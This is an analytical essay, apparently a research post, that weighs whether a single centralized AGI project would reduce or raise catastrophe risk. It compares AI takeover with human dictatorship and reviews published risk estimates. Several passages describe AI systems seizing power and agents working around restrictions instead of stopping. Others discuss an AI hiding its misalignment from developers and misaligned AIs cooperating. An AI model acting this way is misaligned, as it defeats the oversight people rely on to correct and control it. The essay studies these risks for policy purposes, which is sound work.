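An example with invented numbers shows how much this second step matters. Suppose 90 percent of AIs have good values and 10 percent have bad ones, and that a good AI would seize power 1 percent of the time and a bad one 50 percent of the time. After an AI takeover, there is an 85 percent chance that the AI is a bad one. Suppose also that 70 percent of the people in a position to stage a coup are decent and the rest are ruthless, and that decent people would stage one 2 percent of the time and ruthless people 20 percent of the time. After a human takeover, there is an 81 percent chance that the ruler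 is ruthless. The AI that takes over is slightly more likely to be bad than the human, even though far fewer AIs were bad to begin with, because bad values make an AI 50 times more likely to seize power and ruthlessness makes a person only 10 times more likely to.

The strength of that evidence depends on why the AI took over. It might care about people but lack a firm rule against seizing power, in which case it could govern fairly well. Or it might only have pretended to care. The first step is also less secure than it was in early 2025, since the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported on in 2026 sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Training an AI to finish long tasks may not make it as considerate as training it to chat.

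Seven months after making this argument, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind AI takeover, in the AXRP interview. That ranking depends on how likely each one is as well as how bad it would be, so we can't infer his value of *w* from it.

### What a human ruler would still care about

An obvious reply is that even a ruthless dictator probably has friends, enjoys some of the things other people enjoy, and would prefer a world with happy people in it to an empty one, other things being equal. A misaligned AI might fill the universe with something that nobody would recognize as valuable. If so, the bad AI in the example above would be much worse than the bad human.

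The strength of this reply depends partly on ethics. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) points out that, for a total utilitarian, anyone who is conscious or has preferences matters, whether or not they share human preferences. A civilization of misaligned AIs could therefore contain a great deal of value. But if the AIs had killed the people alive today, that value would count for little to someone who cares mainly about those people.

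In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), Seth Herd and a LessWrong user called cousin_it disagree about how well a human ruler would treat everyone else. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers mistreated their subjects mainly because they wanted something from them or feared being overthrown. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, brutalized the Congolese for rubber. Herd argues that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's labor or have to fear a revolt, and could make everyone rich just by asking it to.

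Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, adds that many of the deaths under dictators came from incompetence and bad information. In one case, a Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. An honest AI adviser would have warned against the plan. Herd also expects people with secure power to become better over time, because they would have centuries to reflect and no rivals to defeat. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one person controls superintelligence for as long as they want, but is very unsure of this estimate.

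cousin_it notes that Leopold was good to the Belgians but horrible to the Congolese, who had less power to resist him. Being unneeded doesn't protect people either, since the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labor but still mistreated them. Herd's answer is that it wanted their land. cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would keep an AI adviser that argued, because governments already object to AI that restricts them, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

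The main disagreement is about whether people are generous when generosity costs them almost nothing. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Hadshar points out that rich countries let people in poor countries starve, even though they could fairly easily afford to prevent it. She thinks mass starvation is a serious possibility if AI replaces everyone's work and a few companies or countries hold all the power. In Herd's favor, a politician has to persuade voters to pay for foreign aid, while an all-powerful ruler would only have to order it. But the ruler would still have to think of helping and continue to want to.

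Hadshar thinks that even a comfortable population living on the ruler's handouts would have a much worse future than one that could decide things for itself. This is probably the most important reason not to set *w* close to zero. Most of the value at stake may lie in what humanity does over a very long time, and a benevolent ruler with narrow tastes could waste most of it without hurting anyone.

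Herd's estimate is also based on a different comparison. The essay mainly compares one ruler with a world in which many people control AI that can invent new weapons, and Herd would prefer not to build such AI yet. The alternative to a single project is a handful of regulated companies, which is much less frightening than that world.

### One ruler or a hundred

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says that a coup leaving ten people in power would be very bad, but clearly better than one leaving a single person in power. Ten people hold more moral views between them and have to argue and compromise, and a group is slightly less likely to consist of psychopaths. He thinks rule by a hundred would still be pretty bad.

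Davidson also thinks people underrate competence. A ruler has to handle pandemics and keep conflicts from escalating, and good intentions aren't enough for either. AI could make almost anyone competent, but only if they listened to it. Davidson guesses that President Trump wouldn't give up tariffs even if a very smart AI told him they were bad for the economy, and notes that a ruler could program the AI to agree. An extremely loyal AI might even make its owner less competent, by approving of whatever they said last.

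Davidson expects the head of an AI company to be a more competent dictator than a head of state, although he thinks some company heads are too dogmatic. If he is right, *w* differs slightly between a government project, which is more likely to produce a presidential dictatorship, and competing companies, which are more likely to produce a corporate one. The formula uses one value of *w* for both, which would make a government project look slightly better than it should. Someone who thinks presidents have better values than chief executives would correct it in the other direction.

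Among a ruler's values, Davidson cares most about open-mindedness. He cares less about which moral theory the ruler holds, because nobody knows which one is right. He would much prefer a ruler who lets people develop and argue for many different ideologies to one who imposes a single vision of society, even an attractive one.

### One country or the world

A takeover of one country could leave most of humanity free. Davidson imagines the United States remaining a democracy while Xi Jinping uses AI to make his control of China permanent. If a dictator permanently controls a quarter of the world's resources and wastes 80 percent of their value, and everyone else is unaffected, *w* is 0.2.

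An American dictator might also take power in other countries, though. A country far ahead in AI could conquer others or give a foreign politician exclusive access to superintelligence. It could also sell other governments AI that was secretly loyal to it. A single project that pooled American chips to gain a large lead would make this easier, so although that lead might reduce the risk of AI takeover, it could also raise *w*.

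Herd's optimism applies least to a ruler who controls only one country, because it depends on the ruler having no rivals. An American dictator who still had to compete with China would have reasons to exploit people and to spend everything on weapons. cousin_it expects the rulers who care least about ordinary people to win such a competition, because helping people uses up resources. A national takeover may therefore harm fewer people than a global one but treat them worse.

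### Could anyone undo it?

Dictatorships have usually ended, because dictators grow old and the people they depend on may turn against them. Dictators also have to share some of their power to guard against revolt. Loyal AI would free a ruler from depending on other people, as Davidson explains in an 80,000 Hours interview, and superintelligence might also keep the ruler from dying of old age.

A human takeover, as defined here, requires lasting control, so a dictatorship that fell after ten years wouldn't count. It would still be terrible for the people living under it, and that harm belongs in *x*, with the other effects. Even lasting control might not be permanent. A human ruler can have a change of heart, and Herd thinks rulers are unlikely to bind themselves to a fixed plan, since that would mean giving up their freedom. A misaligned AI would have much less reason to hand power back.

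If the future is very long, this possibility could matter a lot. Suppose permanent rule by one person has a *w* of 0.9, but a ruler who returns power within a century does only 0.05 as much harm as an AI takeover. With a one in three chance that power returns, the average *w* is 0.62. But a ruler's views can also get worse. A person whom nobody contradicts may come to think of other people as less real, as cousin_it warns, and no one would be able to intervene. (The chance that the ruler later loses power to misaligned AI is already part of *a*, so it doesn't count here.)

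### Eight orders of magnitude

In their Forethought essay on world government, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that replacing an autocracy with a coalition of democracies would increase moral diversity far more than replacing that coalition with the whole world would. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude. Going from a hundred million to all 8 billion adds nearly two more.

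This is true if we count in powers of ten, but it isn't obvious that we should. If value were proportional to the number of people represented, the coalition of a hundred million people would provide about 1 percent of the benefit of including everyone, which is hardly better than the dictator.

It may be more useful to ask what each extra person in charge contributes. Suppose one person in a hundred has values that would lead to an excellent future, and we choose the people in charge at random. The table compares three assumptions about how the result depends on the number of people in charge.

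| People represented | Each tenfold increase helps equally | One person with good values is enough | Result is proportional to good people's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 20% | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | 81% | 100% | 1% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The percentages are average results, where 100 percent is the best possible. The first column of results matches Hadshar and MacAskill's way of counting. The second could be right if people with different values can trade, so that anyone who cares about the best use of distant galaxies can get some in exchange for things others want more. Almost all of the gain from adding people to the ruling group then comes from the first few hundred. If a future without a takeover is worth 100 and an AI takeover is worth 0, *w* is 0.99 for a single ruler but 0.37 for a group of a hundred.

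In the last column, including more people doesn't help on average. A single ruler has a 1 percent chance of using all resources well, while a world of 8 billion people is certain to use 1 percent of them well. Someone who considers these two prospects equally good has no reason here to prefer democracy. But if the first good uses of resources matter more than later ones, the certain 1 percent is better. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* assumes that value is proportional to resources, and notes that diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity.

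The same analysis leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the fact that people who seize power in coups aren't a random sample, both of which favor spreading power more widely. It also suggests that people with different values might improve each other's views by arguing, whereas a lone dictator might hear only from yes-men who depend on the dictator for everything.

The number of rulers would matter much less if nearly everyone came to the same moral conclusions after enough thought. In that case, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. Herd expects something like this convergence, toward a roughly libertarian form of utilitarianism. One reader compared this expectation to a Christian's inability to imagine that someone might never try worshipping God.

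If numbers do matter, a coalition project has an advantage that *d* doesn't capture. Several countries would probably still have a say if its governing board ever took over the world, so the takeover would be less bad than one by an American president.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

A human takeover could also be much worse than an AI takeover. An AI that doesn't care about people might kill them for their resources, but it would have no reason to punish them, whereas some humans would. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns about sadists and, perhaps more worryingly, fanatics who think it is right to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers. Those wrongdoers might include everyone who rejects the fanatics' ideology, which is most of humanity.

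Fanatics are a problem for Herd's argument because they can have empathy, and be kind to fellow believers, while sincerely thinking that everyone else deserves hell. Herd believes that less than 1 percent of people are plainly sadistic toward most others, but accepts that such people are more common among the powerful. He gives a 1 to 10 percent chance of a truly horrible outcome under the people most likely to control AGI.

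Whether that chance pushes *w* above 1 depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose a future without a takeover is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a decent ruler produces a future worth 80. With a 5 percent chance of a horrible ruler who produces a future worth −100, *w* is only 0.29. It reaches 1 if the horrible future is about 15 times as bad as the future without a takeover is good. The required ratio is about 7 if the chance is 10 percent, and about 79 if it is 1 percent. Many people who give priority to preventing extreme suffering would accept such ratios, and they have good reason to treat a human takeover as the worse catastrophe. However, misaligned AI might also create suffering, for instance in conflicts with other AIs, and that would lower *w*.

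### How *w* changes the answer

The table applies the formula, with *c* at 10 percent, first to a fairly favorable project and then to a less favorable one. A higher *w* raises the break-even point for both, almost in proportion for the favorable project but more slowly for the less favorable one.

| Badness of human takeover (*w*) | Break-even if *r* is 30% and *d* is 5 points | Break-even if *r* is 15% and *d* is 10 points |
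|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 27% |
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 2 | 32% | 69% |

Lowering *w* from 1 to 0.5 halves the favorable project's break-even point, from 16 to 8 percent. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 20 percent should support that project unless they think a human takeover is more than 1.2 times as bad as an AI takeover. They should support the less favorable project only if they think a human takeover is at most about a third as bad.

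A range of 0.2 to 1 seems reasonable for *w*. The low end suits someone who expects most rulers to be kind and open to advice, or expects a takeover to stay within one country. The high end suits someone who thinks one person's tastes would waste nearly all of the future, or who agrees with Davidson that the AI might have better values than the person. Setting *w* above 1 mostly requires a strong concern about deliberate cruelty. Between 0.2 and 1, the favorable project's break-even point runs from 3 to 16 percent, so disagreement about the character of dictators can matter as much as disagreement about whether the project would make AI safer.

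## Do the published estimates fall on opposite sides of the line?

Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, puts the risk that AI systems take control at about 70 percent. Four of the five break-even points in the first set of worked cases lie between those figures. By these estimates, Kokotajlo should favor a single project in those four cases and Davidson and Hadshar should not, but all three oppose one.

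### What people have estimated

Each figure in the table comes from someone who has also taken a position on how many frontier projects there should be.

| Who and when | Event | Time span | Condition | Estimate | View of a single project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, December 2024 | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | — | — | Below 10% | Probably net bad |
| Davidson, 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the US | 30 years | — | About 10% | Prefers two projects to one or six |
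| Davidson, 2025 | Coup in the US from existing political trends | 30 years | AI has no effect | About 2% | Same |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | — | Roughly today's safety effort | 45% | Co-wrote a plan for dozens of developers |
| Kokotajlo, September 2025 | A good future | — | — | 25–30% | Wanted international coordination and votes on AI's values |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AI systems take control | — | — | 70% | Opposes any monopoly |
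| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Total catastrophe | — | Plan A happens | About 15% | Same |

Davidson gave both his figures in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, and called 10 percent a high risk. He expects AI to improve quickly while almost nothing restrains AI companies and too little restrains the president.

Kokotajlo gave his 70 percent figure in an interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. He meant the chance of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, but many people took the headline to mean human extinction, according to Hamamoto, who analyzed the interview for a company blog. Two weeks later, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said loss of control was more likely than not if companies keep racing. Even under Plan A, the slowdown that *AI 2040* recommends, he gave about a 15 percent chance of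 total catastrophe. Rodriguez, in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, reported Kokotajlo's earlier figure, which is the chance of a good future rather than a bad one.

All of these numbers come from people who prefer an alternative to a single project. The main arguments for one depend less on numbers. Aschenbrenner is optimistic about alignment. MacAskill has become more confident that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Hausenloy and colleagues are worried enough that their proposed MAGIC would stop building if it couldn't prove its systems safe. Scher gave 5 percent per project as an example rather than a forecast. We can tell roughly who is more worried, but not which of them would put the risk above 16 percent.

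The people in the table also influence each other. Greenblatt and MacAskill commented on drafts of Davidson and Hadshar's note, and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040* with four colleagues. Their shared fear of a monopoly is therefore weaker evidence than if they had come to it independently.

### Putting the estimates in the same terms

Davidson's 10 percent is the overall chance of a coup, whereas *c* is the chance of a human takeover given that AI hasn't taken over. If a coup and an AI takeover never happen together and *a* is 10 percent, *c* is 10/90, or about 11 percent. If *a* were 70 percent, *c* would be 10/30, or about 33 percent. But Davidson would probably give a lower overall figure if he thought AI would usually take over first, so we can't combine his estimate of coups with Kokotajlo's estimate of AI takeover.

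The 11 percent is also an average over whatever arrangements Davidson expects, which may include a single project. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a single project, and that it would add 10 percentage points to the risk. Then *c* is about 9 percent, and the risk with a single project is 19 percent.

The 8-point difference between Davidson's 10 percent and his 2 percent is how much AI adds to the risk of a coup. It shouldn't be used as *d*, which counts only the extra risk from merging competing companies, because those companies could cause many of the same coups without merging.

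If AGI arrives well within 30 years, Davidson's 30-year figure covers most of the risk there will ever be. Once AI is capable enough, he expects the danger to appear and be settled within about four years. After that, AI systems that obey the law and report attempted power grabs could make coups much harder than they are today. Because the risk isn't spread evenly over the 30 years, dividing his figure by six wouldn't give the risk for the next five. When the interviewer asked about five years, Davidson found the question very hard and gave no number, though he couldn't rule out a coup that soon if AI automates AI research.

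An American coup is also not quite the same event as a human takeover. The 11 percent figure could be too high for *c* because some coups wouldn't last, or too low because a dictator could take over another country or a small group could gain control without a coup. Either way, the break-even point barely depends on *c* at this level, as the worked cases showed.

Kokotajlo's 2025 figure is much harder to convert, because many things could prevent a good future. Suppose AI takeover and human takeover are the only two. If *a* is 70 percent, a 25 to 30 percent chance of a good future implies that *c* is between zero and 17 percent. If *a* is only 55 percent, which is still "more likely than not," *c* is between 33 and 44 percent. So the figure is compatible with both almost no risk of dictatorship and a very large one.

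The value of *w* depends on whether "AI takeover" means AI taking control or AI killing everyone. Suppose half of AI takeovers cause extinction and the other half are half as bad as extinction. The average AI takeover is then three quarters as bad as extinction, so a human takeover that is 0.6 times as bad as extinction has a *w* of 0.8. Someone who counts milder outcomes as AI takeovers should therefore raise both *a* and *w*, and those changes partly cancel.

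Some evidence can't be converted into a probability. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin with companies a few months from automating AI research, and they usually end with AI systems that could easily take over if they wanted to. But the person playing the AIs decides whether they want to take over, so the share of games that end in takeover isn't a forecast. In one game, the AIs were aligned, and the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

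Other catastrophes fit neither *a* nor *c*. In the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess" of several problems. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI and terrorists use it in an attack. The US government then restricts new models to AI labs and national security work, China starts its own secret project, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. The resulting war would belong in *x*, with the other effects. A single project could easily make this scenario more likely, since it would also keep the best models inside a small, secretive institution.

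### Which side of the line?

An estimate of 9 percent, just within Davidson and Hadshar's limit, is below four of the five break-even points. The fifth is 8 percent, which assumes that the project removes 30 percent of the risk of AI takeover, that it adds 5 percentage points of human takeover risk, and that a human takeover is half as bad as an AI takeover. Someone who accepted those assumptions and the 9 percent estimate should support the project, even though they would think AI takeover quite unlikely.

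Their verdict therefore also depends on their view that centralizing wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover, since a low *a* isn't enough on its own. If a project removed only 5 percent of that risk and still added 5 percentage points of human takeover risk, the break-even point would be 35 percent with *w* at 0.5 and 54 percent with *w* at 1, so they could triple their estimate of *a* and still oppose the project.

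Davidson's estimate of coup risk is also a rough guide to the size of *d*. Suppose *c* is 10 percent, *a* is 9 percent and the two catastrophes are equally bad. If a single project increased the risk of human takeover by a fifth, to 12 percent, it would have to remove 23 percent of the risk of AI takeover to break even. If it increased the risk of human takeover by half, it would have to remove 59 percent. If it doubled that risk, it would do more harm than good even if it made AI takeover impossible.

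Greenblatt's 45 percent is above every break-even point except the highest, 56 percent, and Kokotajlo's 70 percent is above all five. With *a* at 70 percent and the two catastrophes equally bad, a project that added 10 points of human takeover risk would need to remove only about 5 percent of the risk of AI takeover. It may seem inconsistent for Greenblatt or Kokotajlo to reject such a project.

One explanation is that they are comparing it with something better than the present race. If a single project removed 30 percent of a 70 percent risk, a 49 percent risk would remain, more than three times what Kokotajlo expects under Plan A. But Plan A probably won't happen. 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance, slightly higher than the range Friedman reported. Someone who thinks the race will probably continue still needs to know whether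 a single project would be better than the race.

A single project can be better than the race and still not be worth campaigning for. Suppose the project also raises the risk of human takeover from 10 to 20 percent, and the two catastrophes are equally bad. The expected loss is 0.73 if the race continues, 0.59 with the single project, and 0.24 under Plan A, assuming Plan A leaves the risk of human takeover at 10 percent. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely would then do as much good as making the single project 3.6 points more likely. Kokotajlo could reasonably spend his time on Plan A even if he preferred a single project to the race.

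But he seems to object to a monopoly more strongly than that, and a high *c* can help explain why. *AI 2040* argues that if companies race and somehow succeed at alignment, a tiny group or even one person will control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of their options would amount to taking over the world. If *c* is high, preventing an AI takeover often leads to a human one. With *a* at 70 percent, *r* at 30 percent and *c* at 10 percent, the project is worthwhile unless it adds more than 37 points of human takeover risk. With *c* at 50 percent, the limit falls to 21 points.

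Even 21 points is a lot, so someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo would reject a single project as worse than the race only if they thought it would be extremely dangerous politically or do little for safety. The second reason seems more plausible for an American project, because it would still be racing China.

The published estimates of AI takeover risk fall on opposite sides of many break-even points, but the break-even points vary even more than the estimates. If *r* is 30 percent, *d* is 3 points and *w* is 0.2, which are within the ranges that seemed reasonable earlier, the break-even point is 2 percent, and Davidson and Hadshar's estimate could easily be above it. If *r* is zero, no estimate short of certainty is high enough.

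### Do higher estimates go with support for one project?

Some people who are more worried about AI takeover favor a single project and others oppose it, and the same is true of people who are less worried. The estimate of takeover risk therefore doesn't determine people's positions, since otherwise only the more worried would favor a single project.

| | Favors a single project | Prefers something else |
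|---|---|---|
| More worried about AI takeover | Scher; Hausenloy and colleagues | Kokotajlo; Greenblatt |
| Less worried | Aschenbrenner | Davidson and Hadshar; the author of *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* |

This sample is too small to measure a correlation, and it isn't random. But it shows that someone can give a high estimate without supporting a single project, and that someone who gives a low estimate can still support one.

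Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for one company, or even a few, to dominate AI. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, while the others checked what they were doing. There would be no global regulator, and Kokotajlo says the misconception that frustrates him most is that Plan A concentrates power in one.

Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether the powers Plan A gives the US and Chinese governments would be a big drawback for someone who expected alignment to be easier. Governments would decide which algorithms were safe and how companies could use their computing power, and a would-be dictator might abuse that. Kokotajlo disagreed strongly. He thinks even someone who didn't worry about losing control of AI should like Plan A, because slower progress and open research make it hard for anyone to build a decisive lead in secret. Rodriguez's concern is still reasonable,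 since a president could enforce the rules selectively. But Kokotajlo's answer shows that he doesn't think the choice depends on *a*.

Greenblatt's estimate for something like today's race is 25 points lower than Kokotajlo's, but they recommend the same plan. When Rodriguez asked about the biggest disagreements among its authors, Kokotajlo said they had argued about whether research should be completely public or ordinary auditing would be enough, and about whether the United States should regulate its own companies before negotiating with China. He didn't mention the probability of takeover.

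Kokotajlo's ideas about how to limit human power have also changed more than his pessimism. In September 2025, he told Rodriguez that power would probably end up in a few AI systems, and that the realistic way to share it was to let everyone vote on those systems' values. By July 2026, he was emphasizing many competing developers, though he was still very worried about AI takeover.

How someone ranks AI takeover against extreme power concentration doesn't predict their position either. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* places its subject among the world's most pressing problems, with AI takeover at the top. Kokotajlo also ranks AI takeover higher, as Davidson did in the AXRP interview, yet Kokotajlo's estimate of takeover risk is at least seven times as high as Davidson's.

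*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* fits the expected pattern better. It treats AI takeover as possible but less likely than the author once thought, and its main concern is concentrated power. It opposes measures that would reduce competition among AI companies or limit advanced AI to a select few, but it considers a verified pause worth studying and welcomes the parts of Plan A that spread power. MacAskill fits the pattern too, since he became more hesitant about a coalition as he became more optimistic about alignment.

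Higher estimates seem to predict support for slowing AI down better than they predict a preferred number of developers. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Scher, and Hausenloy and colleagues would all accept long delays, while Aschenbrenner wants to build AGI fast and the *2030* essay favors narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. This makes sense because the case for a delay depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is, while the case for a monopoly also depends on who would run it.

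One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note made this distinction bluntly. The commenter expected President Trump to put someone careless in charge, and opposed a single project for as long as Trump was in office. Someone with that view could become more worried about AI and, for the same reason, more opposed to a single project.

A complete halt is another option for people with high estimates. *AI 2040* calls it Plan S, for "shut it all down." Kokotajlo thinks it might prevent concentrated power even better than Plan A would, and says he would lean toward it if he were convinced that an international agreement could last for decades. His choice between the two depends more on whether an agreement could last than on the exact risk of AI takeover.

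### Would a higher estimate change the critics' minds?

A LessWrong reader told Davidson and Hadshar that their arguments seemed to depend entirely on a low probability of AI takeover. The reader argued that concentrated power is a problem only if people hold the power, and a misaligned AI wouldn't leave them any. If AI takeover is likely, or if the gap between human-level and superhuman AI is small, what matters is the quality of the first project to get there, not how many others are close behind.

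The first part of this objection is correct, and the formula already allows for it. If *a* is 70 percent and a single project doesn't change it, the added risk of human takeover matters in only 30 percent of cases, so ten extra points of that risk do 3 points of harm. A high *a* therefore reduces the harm, but the project still isn't worthwhile because it has no benefit to offset those 3 points.

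The second part weakens the arguments both for and against merging projects. If the first project to reach AGI wins before anyone can respond, competitors can't restrain it, so *d* is small. But they also can't take their own gambles, which weakens Scher's argument for merging them. The number of projects would then matter mainly because it affects how hurried and competent the winner is.

Davidson and Hadshar replied that their estimate is lower than many people's but higher than many others', and that even a much higher estimate wouldn't settle the question. Centralizing might worsen the race with China and so increase the risk of AI takeover. Racing among Western companies might be a small problem by comparison, because governments can regulate it and companies sometimes compete to be safer. It also isn't obvious that a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one, since some dictatorships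 could be worse than extinction.

The first two points, which are about *r*, are the strongest part of the reply. If China's reaction makes *r* negative, a higher *a* can strengthen the case against a single project. Suppose the project makes AI takeover 10 percent more likely in relative terms and adds 5 points of human takeover risk, with *c* at 10 percent and the two catastrophes equally bad. The project's net harm is then equivalent to 5.3 points of AI takeover risk when *a* is 9 percent, and 6.8 points when *a* is 50 percent.

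Last, the reader clearly disagreed about *w*. The reader didn't want either the Defense Department or a private company to control humanity's future, but preferred almost any human group to losing control by accident. With *w* at 0.1, *r* at 30 percent and *d* at 5 points, the break-even point is only 2 percent. Someone with this view could support a single project without a high *a*, as long as the project would make AI meaningfully safer.

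The reader was right that the estimate matters but overstated how much depends on it. The reply would be much less convincing to someone who thought a single project could remove a third of the risk. To persuade that person, Davidson and Hadshar would need to defend either their low estimate or a high value of *wd*.

### Which input divides them?

We can test which disagreement matters most by giving two people different values for everything except *c*, which is 10 percent for both. The critic's *a* is consistent with Davidson and Hadshar's limit, and the other numbers are illustrative.

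- The critic thinks *a* is 9 percent, *r* is 5 percent, *d* is 10 points and *w* is 1.
- The supporter thinks *a* is 40 percent, *r* is 40 percent, *d* is 5 points and *w* is 0.5.

The table shows how good or bad each of them would judge a single project to be if they adopted one of the other's values. Results are in percentage points of AI takeover risk, and a positive number means the project does more good than harm.

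| Value adopted from the other person | Critic's result | Supporter's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.7 | +13.3 |
| AI takeover risk (*a*) | −4.4 | +1.1 |
| Share removed (*r*) | −6.2 | +0.4 |
| Human takeover risk added (*d*) | −4.2 | +11.4 |
| Badness of human takeover (*w*) | −4.1 | +10.6 |

Neither the supporter nor the critic switches sides after adopting just one of the other's values. The supporter comes closest to switching with the critic's *r* or *a*, because the project's benefit is roughly *a* times *r*. If the critic adopts two of the supporter's values, only the combination of *a* and *r* changes the answer, to +6.8. The critic would therefore have to be persuaded both that AI is dangerous and that a single project would make it safer.

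Much of the disagreement about *a* is over whether developers would notice that an AI was misaligned. *2030* describes today's models as having "bounded misalignment." They may take shortcuts or break unstated rules, but their failures are related to the task, and they don't secretly pursue another goal. It says that if this changes, developers who monitor their models throughout training should see warning signs. Kokotajlo worries that a capable AI might realize it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. He thinks three months is far too little time to solve alignment, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough without help from trustworthy AI researchers.

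The disagreement about *r* is partly about whether different companies' AI systems would fail together. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson said that with many projects, a coup would require people from many companies to conspire, which he considers much less likely than one person trying to seize power. But he thinks that if one company's AI is misaligned, the others' probably are too, because of a flaw in how they all train AI, and that the misaligned AIs might even work together. On this view, extra projects make a human takeover much harder without adding much to the risk of an AI takeover, so a merger has a high *d* and a low *r*. Scher instead treats the projects' risks as partly independent, which makes *r* much higher.

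Davidson's argument is strongest for companies that use similar methods, as the leading American ones do. It is weaker against the concern that racing makes every company careless at once. A merger could reduce that shared risk even if the companies' systems would all have failed in the same way. Whether it would depends on China and on the government in charge, and Davidson and Hadshar are most skeptical about these.

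People also disagree about *d*, sometimes even about its sign. Aschenbrenner fears chief executives more than presidents, while Kokotajlo fears both. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo as saying there is a very real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy, because superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would be extremely useful in a domestic power struggle.
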